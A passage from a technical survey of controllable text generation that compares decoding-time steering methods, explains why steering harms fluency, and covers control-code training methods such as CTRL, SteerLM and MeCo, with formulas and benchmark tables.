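This method resembles DExperts with an expert and no anti-expert. A smaller β strengthens control, the opposite of its effect in reward-augmented decoding. Each token requires one pass through each model, so generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with two 7-billion-parameter models. Transfer-Q, which writes a short continuation for each of ten candidates before choosing a token, took 130.5 seconds.

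Xu and colleagues also compared GenARM with ARGS, which applies a reward model trained on complete replies to unfinished ones. ARGS often produced gibberish as its replies grew longer, as one might expect from Rashid and colleagues' proof.

In GenARM, a 7-billion-parameter reward model guided a 70-billion-parameter base model and closed more than 70% of the gap between that model and a version trained directly on preference data. GenARM can also combine several reward models, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, with an adjustable exponent for each. *PARM* (2025) and *UniARM* (2026) use a single reward model to balance several objectives.

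Xu and colleagues proved that defining rewards this way doesn't limit which distributions over complete replies the method can target. But the proof doesn't cover token-by-token sampling, which generally produces a different distribution because multiplying and rescaling probabilities at each step doesn't account for how well the rest of the reply is likely to score.

### Value functions

A value function gives the average reward the base model would receive if it finished the text from the current point. Suppose that after "The painting was", the base model writes "good" with probability 0.4 and "bad" with probability 0.6, and that its completions receive an average reward of 0.9 after "good" and 0.1 after "bad". The value of "The painting was" is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

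Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, used this idea to ask which next-token distribution gives the best trade-off between expected reward and KL divergence from the base model. The answer is

p̃(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) ∝ p(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) · e^(λV(x_{1:t}))

where V is the value function and λ is the control strength. This gives exponential reweighting a justification that the earlier methods lacked. At each step, no other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher expected value. However, V assumes that the base model will finish the text without further control, and the KL divergence is only an indirect measure of fluency.

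Mudgal and colleagues trained V in two ways. In the first, which follows FUDGE, the base model finishes many texts and V is trained to predict the final reward from each unfinished version. They proved that this leads to the same solution as training on the true values, because random differences between endings average out. The second, CD-Q, trains V so that its value for each unfinished text matches the average value after one more token, as in the calculation above. CD-Q can learn from existing texts, but training it requires the base model's next-token probabilities.

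The same value function can also score longer pieces of text. In the blockwise version, the base model generates *K* continuations of, for example, 32 tokens each, and the method continues from the one with the highest value. For helpfulness and harmlessness, this worked substantially better than reweighting individual tokens, which gave little improvement over other methods. Larger blocks gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

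The method probably helps fluency because the base model writes each block without interference, as it does when PPLM ranks complete samples. But the method can choose only from what the base model writes, and it has to generate *K* times as much text.

### Intervening only where needed

Exponential reweighting changes the probabilities at almost every step, even when the base model would have produced an acceptable text on its own. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, reduce these unnecessary changes. In their method, V is the probability that the finished reply will be safe. The method removes every token whose value is below a threshold *c* and rescales the rest:

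p̃(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) ∝ p(x_t | x_{1:t−1}) if V(x_{1:t}) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

If every token passes the filter, the probabilities don't change. If some fail, the others keep their relative probabilities. In the painting example, a filter that removed only "of" would raise "good" from 0.02 to 0.05, compared with 0.77 under DExperts at α = 2. Filtering can still force a bad choice if "good" is the only token that passes.

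The threshold also limits how often the filter disturbs a reply that would have been safe anyway. If *s* is the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely, the share of safe replies disturbed is at most

c / (1 − c) × the average of (1 − s) / s

where the average is over the prompts behind the safe replies. If *s* is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe replies, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 3%. The reason is that, under the base model, the value after the next token is on average equal to the value before it. A reply that ends safely is therefore unlikely to have had a very low value along the way.

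This guarantee requires the true value function, but in practice a small network estimates it from the base model's hidden states. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold using a separate collection of safe replies, which restores a guarantee on the rate of unnecessary interventions. The method needs more access to the base model than FUDGE, GeDi or DExperts do, since an API that returns only token probabilities doesn't provide hidden states.

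To generate a token, the method draws several candidates from the base model and accepts the first one that passes. If none pass, it takes the candidate with the highest value, so it can still produce an unsafe reply.

Einbinder and colleagues tested the filter on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and compared it with ARGS, controlled decoding and another reward-guided method. At similar levels of safety, the filter's replies were closer in meaning to the base model's than the other methods' replies were, and about as helpful or more helpful. When the researchers added random errors to the value estimates, the filter gave safer replies than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons.

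The same Llama model labeled the value estimator's training data for safety and judged the final replies, so the absolute safety scores may be too high. This matters less for the comparison between methods, because they all used the same estimator. The tests also measured similarity, helpfulness and general quality, but did not rate fluency separately. Selective filtering suits safety, where most replies need no change. It would save less for a goal such as making neutral text consistently positive, because most of the base model's replies would need steering.

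## Why decoding-time control costs fluency

A filter that keeps most of the base model's choices does little harm to the text. In the limit, filtering controls the text with the smallest possible loss of fluency, so any larger loss needs another explanation.

### The cheapest possible control

Suppose the attribute is a yes-or-no property of the finished text that a perfect judge can recognise. The simplest way to sample from p(x|a) is to let the base model generate complete texts and discard those without the attribute. The remaining texts are unchanged outputs of the base model, so none is less grammatical than before.

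Filtering still changes the distribution. If a share p(a) of the base model's texts has the attribute, each surviving text becomes 1/p(a) times as likely as it was. The ratio of new to old probability is the same for all of them, so the KL divergence is simply the logarithm of that ratio:

KL = ln(1 / p(a)) = −ln p(a)

If 2% of a model's texts are positive, restricting it to positive texts makes each one 50 times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln 50, or about 3.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

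No other way of always producing the attribute has a lower KL divergence from the base model. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, use a result from information geometry which implies that, for any distribution q containing only texts with the attribute,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|a)) − ln p(a)

The first term on the right is the distance from q to the filtered distribution. It can't be negative, so the distance from q to the base model is at least −ln p(a). A system that always wrote the same positive sentence would also meet the condition, but if the base model gave that sentence a probability of one in a billion, the system's distance from the base model would be 20.7 nats. *Probabilistic Management of OCR Data using an RDBMS* (2011), a paper about storing scanned text in databases, proves the minimum in a few lines.

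To turn nats into perplexity, suppose the base model also scores the texts. The average of −ln p(x) over the new texts equals their entropy, which measures how varied they are, plus the KL divergence. If the entropy doesn't change, 3.9 nats spread over 20 tokens adds 0.196 per token, and perplexity rises by a factor of e^0.196, or about 22%. Over 50 tokens, 3.9 nats would raise it by only 8%. If the filtered texts are less varied, perplexity rises less and may fall.

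This rise means only that positive remarks are less predictable under the base model, not that the writing is worse. For someone who wants positive text, it is a gain. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) filters out texts with non-standard token splits, and proves that if the target texts never have such splits, filtering brings the model closer to them by exactly this −ln p(a).

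Published methods raise perplexity much more than perfect filtering would. In the *DExperts* sentiment tests, Liu and colleagues generated continuations of up to 20 tokens. On neutral prompts, half of GPT-2's continuations were already positive, so perfect filtering would raise perplexity by about 3.5%. On negative prompts, none of GPT-2's 25 sampled continuations was positive, so filtering would raise it more, perhaps by the 22% calculated above. Across both kinds of prompt, DExperts had a perplexity 57% above GPT-2's, and GeDi's was about twice GPT-2's. Perfect filtering would raise perplexity by 57% for an attribute found in one text in 8,000. Yet DExperts made only 36% of the continuations of negative prompts positive. The comparison is rough, because Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2 XL and the GPT-2 figure also covers positive prompts, but filtering can't plausibly explain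 an increase this large.

Filtering takes a lot of computation. If 2% of the base model's texts are positive, it has to write 50 on average to get one that passes, and a batch of ten contains a positive text only 18% of the time. Decoding-time methods approximate the filtered distribution in a single attempt, and the extra loss of fluency comes from errors in that approximation.

### Strengths above 1

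Control strength is the power to which the classifier's score is raised. It would make no difference with a perfect classifier that scored every finished text 0 or 1, because those numbers stay the same when raised to any positive power. Real classifiers give scores in between. At strength 1, texts with middling scores remain common, so developers raise the strength to get rid of them. But this also shifts probability among texts that do have the attribute toward those with the highest scores. As the strength increases without limit, the method ends up always producing the single highest-scoring text, however unlikely it is under the base model.

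Optimizing for a classifier's score can make text repetitive, as Khalifa and colleagues found when they trained versions of GPT-2 to write text that a classifier labels very positive. They used training rather than decoding, but the goals are comparable. When the classifier's label was the only reward, the model wrote lines such as "Featuring the highest quality performance performance performance". Adding a KL penalty kept the text grammatical, but 4,418 of 10,000 samples were the same sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" Perplexity would not reveal this repetition. Their method, which trained the model toward the filtered distribution, kept the text varied, although some samples still lacked the attribute.

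*What makes a good conversation?* (2019), an early comparison of ways to control chatbots, noted that weighted decoding can force a feature to appear if its weight is raised high enough, but that this risks pushing the output outside the range of text the model normally produces. The damage can also be uneven across texts. In the *DExperts* tests, PPLM's average perplexity for positive steering was 142, which Liu and colleagues attributed to occasional texts with extremely high perplexity.

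Control at moderate strength can leave fluency almost unchanged. *CausalDetox* (2026) reduces toxicity by changing the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from earlier tokens. At a strength of 5, toxicity fell consistently while perplexity and fluency ratings stayed stable. Perplexity rose only when the strength was 10 and the method changed 36 heads.

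### Judging unfinished text

Even at strength 1, a method follows Bayes' rule only if it uses the true value of p(a | x_{1:t}), the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) explain in *TRACE Back from the Future* that this is a sum over every possible continuation, each weighted by its probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens to go, there are about 10^94 continuations.

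A small invented example shows how a poor estimate damages fluency. A base model starts half its reviews with "Happily" and half with "Sadly". Every "Happily" review turns out positive, but only 2% of "Sadly" reviews do. Exact conditioning on a positive review starts with "Sadly" about 2% of the time. A method that checks only whether the text so far breaks the rule still starts with "Sadly" half the time, and must then force an ending that the base model would write once in 50 attempts. Both methods produce only positive reviews, but the KL divergence from the base model is 0.67 nats for exact conditioning and 1.96 for the other method. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar two-token model to prove that enforcing a constraint token by token departs from the exact conditional distribution.

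TRACE, the method of Weng and colleagues, makes the sum manageable by replacing the base model with a hidden Markov model when looking ahead. In this simpler model, each token depends only on a hidden state, and each state depends only on the one before it. If the classifier is also simple, TRACE can compute the average over all continuations exactly by working backwards from the end of the text. Its classifier multiplies together a fixed weight for each token, so it ignores word order.

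When used to avoid toxicity, this crude classifier with good look-ahead raised GPT-2 Large's perplexity by 8%, from 25.57 to 27.51. The same table lists perplexities of 32.41 for DExperts and 60.03 for GeDi. These perplexities are roughly comparable, but the toxicity scores may not be, because Weng and colleagues took the DExperts and GeDi rows from earlier papers. Plain GPT-2 produced toxic text for 25% of prompts in their own tests, compared with 52% in the *DExperts* paper.

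TRACE's better fluency may come partly from steering more gently than GeDi, which raises its classifier's score to the power of 30, and not only from better estimates. When Weng and colleagues increased TRACE's strength multiplier from 1 to 1.8, toxicity fell further and perplexity rose. They also compared two hidden Markov models for Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, one trained on 1 million samples and the other on 10 million. The model trained on more data improved look-ahead and slightly reduced toxicity, but perplexity was 17.68 instead of 16.78, so fluency did not improve.

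Hidden Markov models are also poor at using the preceding text. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of "they fired the coach after just one", where "season" and "game" are likely next words. Changing "coach" to "employee" barely altered the hidden Markov model's predictions. They instead used the base model's representation of the text to set the hidden state, which cut the hidden Markov model's next-token perplexity by 60%.

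### Attribute words in the wrong place

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, attribute the loss of fluency to where in a sentence a method applies control. If the target topic is the military, for example, a sentence has only a few places where a military word fits, but most methods make such words more likely at every token.

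Their main example uses PPLM to steer GPT-2 towards military topics, starting from the prompt "The potato". At a steering strength of 0.03, the text describes the potato as a popular vegetable in Europe. At 0.06, the plant is the target of a "massive anti-pest attack". At 0.09, the potato becomes "one of the world's first war weapons", and soon afterwards the text breaks down into "it was war war for war". The problem starts after the word "first", where GPT-2's most likely next words are about vegetables and crops, but PPLM ranks "war" highest.

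Their method, CAT-PAW, adds a regulator that multiplies the control strength by a different number at each token. In its simpler, heuristic version, this number is

f = (total probability the base model gives to the attribute's keywords) / τ

where τ is a threshold. For military text, τ was 0.01. If the base model gives military words a total probability of 0.002, the regulator cuts the strength to a fifth, and if it gives them 0.03, the regulator triples the strength. In the potato example, the text now continues with "major crops". It reaches the military in the next sentence through the British navy, at a point where GPT-2 itself ranks "army" and "navy" among the likeliest next words.

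For sentiment, the keywords include both positive and negative words. After "The fruit tastes", for example, the base model may be about to write "awful", so this is a good place to push hard towards "delicious". A second version of the regulator replaces the keyword list with a small network trained to predict how relevant the next token will be to the attribute.

Gu and colleagues measured the trade-off by running each method at many control strengths and fitting a line to perplexity against the probability that the text is positive. A slope of 100 means that raising this probability by 0.1 adds 10 points of perplexity. The table gives their results with the heuristic regulator. Perplexity is averaged over all strengths. Human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 at each method's best setting.

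| Method | Slope before | Slope after | Average perplexity before | Average perplexity after | Human fluency before | Human fluency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 136.68 | 56.84 | 40.71 | 28.32 | 2.73 | 3.03 |
| GeDi | 82.23 | 36.48 | 51.05 | 49.49 | 2.88 | 2.92 |
| DExperts | 64.50 | 29.75 | 56.78 | 56.08 | 3.46 | 3.48 |
| FUDGE | 72.47 | 17.68 | 64.32 | 62.89 | 3.20 | 3.25 |

The slopes fell by more than half for all four methods, which supports the explanation. Weakening control equally at every token would only move a method along its existing curve. The regulator changed the curve itself, so it matters where in the text control is applied.

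However, the slopes make the improvement look larger than it was. Only PPLM became clearly more fluent. For the other three methods, average perplexity fell by less than two points and human ratings barely changed. FUDGE mostly gained control, as the probability of positive text at its best setting rose from 52% to 58%. The tests also used only two prompts, both difficult: "My dog died" and "The food is awful". On 15 easier prompts, FUDGE's slope fell only from 53.61 to 36.67.

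CAT-PAW worked best on toxicity, where most tokens need no steering. The regulator steers only when the base model is about to write something toxic. Adding the regulator to PPLM lowered its average perplexity from 30.61 to 21.86, close to the 19.62 of uncontrolled GPT-2, and also made its text less toxic.

The heuristic regulator depends on the quality of its keyword list. Military words such as "tank", "company" and "win" have common civilian meanings, which sometimes caused errors, and a style such as clickbait has no obvious list of keywords. Gu and colleagues stopped raising the control strength before each method's text degenerated, so their slopes don't cover the strongest settings.

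A later method doesn't need keywords. Shin, Kim and Ko (2025), in *ECO Decoding*, adjust the strength according to how certain the base model is about the next token. They measure this by entropy, which is low when one token is much more likely than the rest. Their analysis found that function words, such as "of" and "the", tend to have low entropy, while nouns, verbs and adjectives have higher entropy and leave more room for control. ECO decoding raises the base model's probabilities to the power

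1 + 1 / (1 + entropy)

The base model's exponent is 2 when the model is certain and 1.25 when its entropy is 3, so a confident base model has more influence. The classifier's score gets an exponent of the same form, based on the entropy of its own scores and multiplied by the overall control strength.

In tests on controlling one attribute of a chatbot's replies, such as emotion, better placement raised accuracy by 0.6 to 5.4 points with a small model and changed grammar scores by less than 0.1. Better placement can therefore add control without making replies less grammatical. But the controlled replies were already about as grammatical as uncontrolled ones, so there was almost no lost fluency to restore. With Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by only 0.23 points.

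### Attribute collapse

*Air-Decoding* blames attribute collapse, the sudden fall in fluency at high strengths, on an imbalance between words that express the attribute and words that don't. It uses the same Bayes' rule calculation as GeDi, with one model of positive text and one of negative text. Each is a frozen GPT-2 with its own short set of trained input vectors. The paper illustrates the problem with two possible next words after "The painting":

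| | "good" | "of" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the positive model | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Probability from the negative model | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Chance of being positive | 0.909 | 0.375 |
| Chance of being positive after reconstruction | 0.667 | 0.46 |

The third row shows GeDi's class probability, which for "good" is 0.10 / 0.11, or 0.909. The control strength, ω, is the exponent on this probability, as in GeDi.

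The fall is sudden partly because each increase of 1 in ω multiplies the odds of "good" against "of" by 0.909 / 0.375, or 2.4. If the base model gives "of" a probability of 0.60 and "good" 0.02, "good" becomes more likely than "of" when ω reaches about 3.8. At slightly higher values of ω, the method almost always writes "The painting good".

Air-Decoding's fix, attribute distribution reconstruction, replaces each probability p from the positive and negative models with −1/ln p before comparing them. For "good", 0.10 becomes 0.434 and 0.01 becomes 0.217, so the chance of being positive drops to 0.667. The words keep their ranking, but the gap between them shrinks.

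In the sentiment tests, reconstruction kept perplexity stable even at high strengths. Without it, one negative sample contained "wasted wasted wasting needless amounts of wasted time". Reconstruction also brought the output closer to what the base model would write. At high strengths, about 20 of the 200 likeliest output tokens were also among the top 200 for both the base model and the attribute, compared with about two without reconstruction.

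The repair works in these tests, but the paper's explanation for it is incomplete. After reconstruction, each increase of 1 in the control strength ω still multiplies the odds of "good" against "of" by about 1.45, and in the example "good" overtakes "of" when ω is about 9 instead of 3.8. The sentiment tests used ω = 140, so a smaller gap between these two words would only delay the collapse.

The formula suggests another reason. A language model would normally give "good" a probability far below 0.10 after "The painting", because the word doesn't fit there. Suppose the positive model gives it 0.001 and the negative model 0.0001. The ratio is still ten to one, so without reconstruction the chance of being positive is still 0.909. With reconstruction it is 0.571, compared with 0.667 for a word with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01. At a strength of 140, that difference favors the word that fits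 by a factor of more than a billion. Reconstruction may therefore work mainly by reducing the influence of words that both models find unlikely. DExperts removes the base model's unlikely tokens before reweighting for the same reason. *Air-Decoding* leaves the fundamental reason for its success to future research.

Other results in the paper fit this reading. The repair depends on how well the two models have learned. With fewer than 500 training texts each, perplexity kept rising with strength despite the reconstruction, while with more than 1,000 it stayed stable. Favoring likely words should also make the text less varied, and distinct-3 did fall from 0.844 at a strength of 10 to 0.785 at 140, so the text lost some quality even when perplexity was stable.

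Collapse was milder for topics, where perplexity without reconstruction rose more gradually. The paper suggests this is because its news training data is more balanced. It also says that CAT-PAW works poorly at high strengths, the range that Gu and colleagues left out. Because reconstruction weakens control at any given ω, the fairest test would compare perplexity at equal accuracy rather than equal strength.

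### Outside the classifier's training domain

A classifier or expert model trained on one kind of text learns other features of that text along with the attribute. The positive expert in DExperts was trained on film reviews. When Liu and colleagues used it alone to continue general web prompts, it tended to steer the text towards films whatever the prompt. On neutral prompts, 80% of its continuations were positive, but its perplexity was 64, more than twice GPT-2's. A model trained on positive web text produced almost as many positive continuations, 77%, with a perplexity of only 31. That model also had far more training data, so the domain alone may not explain the difference in perplexity.

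Liu and colleagues provide a better test with a version of DExperts that uses plain GPT-2 as the expert. In the toxicity tests, the usual expert and anti-expert were both trained on online comments, so their shared style mostly cancels out. With plain GPT-2 as the expert, DExperts also steered the text away from the style of online comments in general. At the same strength, perplexity rose from 32 to 52, distinct-3 fell from 0.84 to 0.73, and the text was more toxic. Matching the domains of the two models therefore improved both control and fluency.

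## Training a model on control codes

Decoding-time methods combine a base model with a separate estimate of the attribute, and errors in that estimate make the text less fluent. Training a single model on labelled text avoids this problem. The model learns p(x|a) from examples, and the user chooses the attribute *a* by putting its label in front of the text.

### How CTRL works

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained CTRL, a 1.63-billion-parameter model, on 140 GB of text in which every sequence began with a control code. The codes came from the text's source, so nobody had to label the text by hand. Wikipedia articles got the code "Wikipedia", Amazon reviews got "Reviews", and posts from the Reddit forum r/nosleep got "Horror".

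Ordinary training teaches a model to predict each token from the tokens before it. CTRL's training also gives it the code, *c*, and minimises

−Σ log p(x_t | x_{1:t−1}, c)

The code is the first token of each training sequence. Because it helps predict the tokens that follow, the model learns to use it. To generate text, the user supplies a code and, optionally, some opening words. Given the code "Horror" and the opening words "A knife", the model continued with "handle pulled through the open hole in the front". Given the code "Reviews" and the same opening words, it continued with "is a tool and this one does the job well".

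Some codes take a second code. "Reviews" can be followed by a rating from 1.0 to 5.0, and a rating of 5.0 without any opening text produced praise for a hair product. For other web pages, the code was the page's URL, and the model learned enough about URLs to respond to invented ones. When given an invented CNN URL about a US president meeting the British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair if the URL contained 2007, and about Trump and May if it contained 2018.

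CTRL can also estimate which source a text resembles by using Bayes' rule to turn p(x|c) into p(c|x). GeDi uses the same calculation to guide another model. CTRL's estimates are sensitive to small details. The best match for "Global warming is a lie." was r/unpopularopinion, but without the full stop it was r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations.

### Why the text stays fluent

A model trained this way doesn't need a classifier to judge unfinished text. In the earlier invented example, about 98% of positive reviews start with "Happily", and a model trained on them under their own control code learns to start that way too. It also learns where positive words belong, so it gives a low probability to "The painting good", which is rare in positive reviews.

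The sampling rule also helps. Keskar and colleagues nearly always took the most likely token, but lowered the scores of tokens already in the text to prevent loops. As evidence of control and fluency, they give sample texts but no accuracy or perplexity scores.

### What control codes give up

CTRL has only about 50 codes, and its developers had to choose them before training. Dathathri and colleagues found no codes for space or the military, two of their seven topics. Adding a code means training the model further, and the original training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

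A control code also carries over the genre of its source. *BOLD* (2021), a dataset for measuring bias in generated text, traces the "Opinion" code to r/changemyview and the "Thought" code to r/showerthoughts. Someone who wants a cheerful paragraph about a lake has to ask for a five-star review, and the result will probably sound like a review, because positive sentiment and the style of Amazon reviews appeared together in training and the code can't select one without the other.

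Finally, the strength of a control code can't be adjusted. A code corresponds to strength 1 in Bayes' rule, so the model is trained to reproduce the labelled texts as they are. If a fifth of five-star reviews are lukewarm, about a fifth of the generated ones should be too. The user can't make the sentiment stronger, but also avoids the damage that strengths above 1 can do.

### Labels for preferences and quality

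Labels can also come from a classifier instead of a text's source. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran a toxicity classifier on every sentence of their training data and put a "good" or "bad" token before each one. The model still learned from toxic sentences, but associated them with the "bad" token. To generate text, the researchers started with the "good" token.

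Training a 124-million-parameter model on control codes reduced the average toxicity score of its unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The text was somewhat less varied than an ordinary model's, but not seriously repetitive. Labelling each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents.

Labelling from the start also worked better than adding labels later. In a test on avoiding personal information, the average score for unwanted content was 0.0013 with labels throughout training and 0.0018 with labels only in the second half. However, Korbak and colleagues used the same automatic scorers to label the training data and to judge the results. The improvement might be smaller if measured with a different toxicity classifier.

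Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced the two labels with levels from 0 to 9 for seven attributes, including quality, humor and toxicity. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a model on human ratings to predict the attribute levels of a reply.
2. Use it to label a larger collection of conversations.
3. Fine-tune a base model to write each reply from the user's message and a list such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9".
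4. Generate new replies with quality set to 9, label them with the levels they actually reach, and fine-tune again.

SteerLM needs no new pretraining, and its levels give the user more choice than a single code does. But the levels are still labels, and they depend on what the raters supplied. *HelpSteer* (2023), a follow-up, used levels from 0 to 4 to match its human ratings.

With GPT-4 as the judge, a 43-billion-parameter SteerLM model had a total score 4.2% higher than ChatGPT 3.5's on 80 test prompts. The evaluation fixed quality and helpfulness at 9 and every other attribute at 0, so it measured how good the replies were, not whether a higher humor level made them funnier. *HelpSteer2* (2024) notes that SteerLM's original training does not explicitly make replies match the requested levels, and adds a training stage that moves the model towards the distribution Bayes' rule would give.

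Training on labels doesn't guarantee fluency either. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reimplemented SteerLM, and the result moved far from its starting model and had very high perplexity. The paper collected training replies differently from the original SteerLM work, so the original may not have this problem.

### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, returned to labels that need no annotation. Their method, MeCo, puts the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% uses plain text so that the model also works without a label. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with domain labels throughout averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, compared with 55.7 for ordinary training and 56.7 for MeCo.

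MeCo matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 50% more data. Its perplexity on ordinary text was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data, so learning the labels did little harm to its ability to predict text.

The addresses also steer the model. Starting the model's text with en.wikipedia.org made it several times less toxic than an ordinary model's unprompted text. Putting the address of a trivia site before commonsense questions raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9%, while the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, lowered it to 53.6%. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. Gao and colleagues did not measure the fluency of the steered text, and the Wikipedia address presumably makes text more encyclopedic as well as less toxic.

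Replacing each address with a random string gave the same average benchmark score, so MeCo's training benefit comes from grouping documents and not from what the addresses mean. Steering with an invented address, however, depends on the model recognising something in the name.

### Mancelle-3B and its separate control channel

Mancelle-3B, a model built by Castillo and colleagues, addresses several weaknesses of control codes. Its set of labels is much larger, the labels can change within a document, and their strength is adjustable.

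The labels come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. Castillo and colleagues started with 65,536 features from Google's Gemma 3 4B. A language model discarded the unclear and inconsistent ones, leaving 16,261. The researchers then grouped features with similar descriptions and selected the 844 groups that best covered the training text. Each group is one semantic unit. Users can combine units to describe a concept that has no unit of its own, but adding a unit would require relabelling the data and retraining the model.

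Each training segment of about 256 tokens comes with a list of some units that are active in it and some that aren't, about a dozen of each on average. A separate encoder network processes this list. The text-generating part of the model receives the encoder's output at every layer but can't change it. In CTRL, by contrast, the code is part of the same sequence as the text. Castillo and colleagues worry that a model that infers its style from the preceding text can drift into a "Reddit mode" after a few Reddit-like sentences.

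During generation, there is no next segment to label, so the model predicts the units itself. Steering blends this prediction with a list of values for the desired concept. At strength 0, the model uses only its prediction, and at strength 6 it uses only the concept's values. These values can come from 144 example texts, half with the concept and half without, or from a one-sentence description.

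In one test, a model steered towards loans and mortgages was asked why Kobe beef is so expensive. At strength 1, the reply was about Japanese cattle and marbling. At strength 6, it described the beef's "high liquidity premiums in international real estate marketplaces", which is grammatical and on topic but nonsense. Descriptions also work badly for negation, as describing the absence of a concept made the model express it more.

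### Why the model learns to use the signal

A model could ignore the encoder and predict the next segment from the preceding text alone. Castillo and colleagues use information theory to show why it shouldn't. Let C be the text so far, Y the next segment and F the list of units. Without F, the lowest possible average training loss per segment is H(Y|C), the uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known. With F, it is H(Y|C,F). The difference is the conditional mutual information:

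I(Y; F | C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C,F)

This is how much information the signal F adds about the next segment beyond what the text already provides. A model can get this part of the reduction in loss only by using F, so training rewards it for doing so.

Suppose the text so far is a recipe, the next segment is about either cooking or mortgages, and the signal indicates only which topic it is. If recipes continue with cooking 98% of the time, the signal provides 0.10 nats of information. If both topics are equally likely, it provides ln 2, or 0.69 nats, about seven times as much.

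Castillo and colleagues therefore made the training documents less predictable. They cut the documents at 15% of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations, so a recipe might continue as a mortgage guide. At these points, the inactive units on the list are those that the original continuation would have activated strongly.

The proof shows that training rewards use of the signal, but it doesn't show that text will be fluent when a user's signal conflicts with the preceding text. It also gives no reason to expect better predictions during ordinary generation, when the model derives the signal from the text it already has. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, splicing increased steering at maximum strength by 12.2% and left fluency unchanged, so most of the steering doesn't depend on splicing.

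### How well Mancelle-3B steers

Castillo and colleagues tested 100 AxBench concepts with 10 instructions each, and a judge model scored every reply from 0 to 2 on each of the benchmark's three measures. The table shows each adjustable method at the strength that gave it the highest concept score. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights for each concept. Pythia-2.8B is an open model of similar size, which the researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

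| Model | Method | Concept | Instruction | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mancelle-3B | Units from examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 |
| Mancelle-3B | Units from a description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 |
| Pythia-2.8B | LoRA | 0.89 | 1.85 | 1.17 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Steering vector | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Prompt, with extra fine-tuning | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 |
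| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | LoRA | 1.03 | 1.94 | 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Steering vector | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.40 |

Mancelle-3B expressed the concepts more strongly than Pythia did with an ordinary prompt or LoRA, but its text was somewhat less fluent. The steering vector scored 1.11 on Pythia, but with the collapse in text quality described earlier. As strength rose from 0 to 6, Mancelle's concept score rose from 0.27 to 1.31, while its combined score for fluency and instruction-following fell only from 1.33 to 1.19.

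Mancelle's lead over a prompted Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on concepts was within the margin of error, and its combined quality score was much lower, at 1.19 compared with 1.70. Most of this gap existed without steering, when Mancelle scored 1.33 and Qwen 1.77. Mancelle was trained on less than 5% as much text as Qwen, counting repeats, and had far less training in following instructions.

The judge may also have been too strict about fluency. When people rated a sample of the replies, they gave a 2 to 73 of the 126 that the judge had given a 1.

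The strongest steering came from a prompted version of Pythia, which beat Mancelle on all three scores. Castillo and colleagues had fine-tuned it on about 361,000 of the themed replies used to fine-tune Mancelle, with the theme written into each prompt. They say the comparison favors this baseline because its training and test prompts shared a template, whereas Mancelle's signals came from the replies themselves in training and from examples or descriptions in the test. That may explain part of the lead, but a developer could use the same template in a real product. These results don't show that strong steering requires labels during pretraining.

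Another version of Pythia was fine-tuned with a SteerLM-style list of Mancelle's units in the prompt. It scored 1.13 for concepts and 1.06 for fluency. Mancelle scored 1.10 and 0.83 with units chosen by the same simple matching of descriptions. Here too, fine-tuning alone gave about as much control as Mancelle, with more fluent text.

The best evidence for the separate channel comes from smaller models trained on the same data. A 412-million-parameter Mancelle model scored 1.51 for concepts and 0.85 for fluency, compared with 0.76 and 0.89 for a prompted 399-million-parameter model without the channel. But this comparison didn't include a fine-tuned baseline like the one that did best at the larger size. Mancelle's steering was generally more robust to adversarial prompts than ordinary prompting or LoRA.

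Labelling the data takes a lot of compute. It used 5% to 10% of Mancelle-3B's compute budget, and the share was that low only because the model saw the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to train without repeats would take about half as much compute as pretraining. MeCo's web addresses took no compute to produce, but when Gao and colleagues had a language model write a short topic for each document instead, the labelling took about as much compute as pretraining their 1.6-billion-parameter model.

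## Learning prompts for a frozen model

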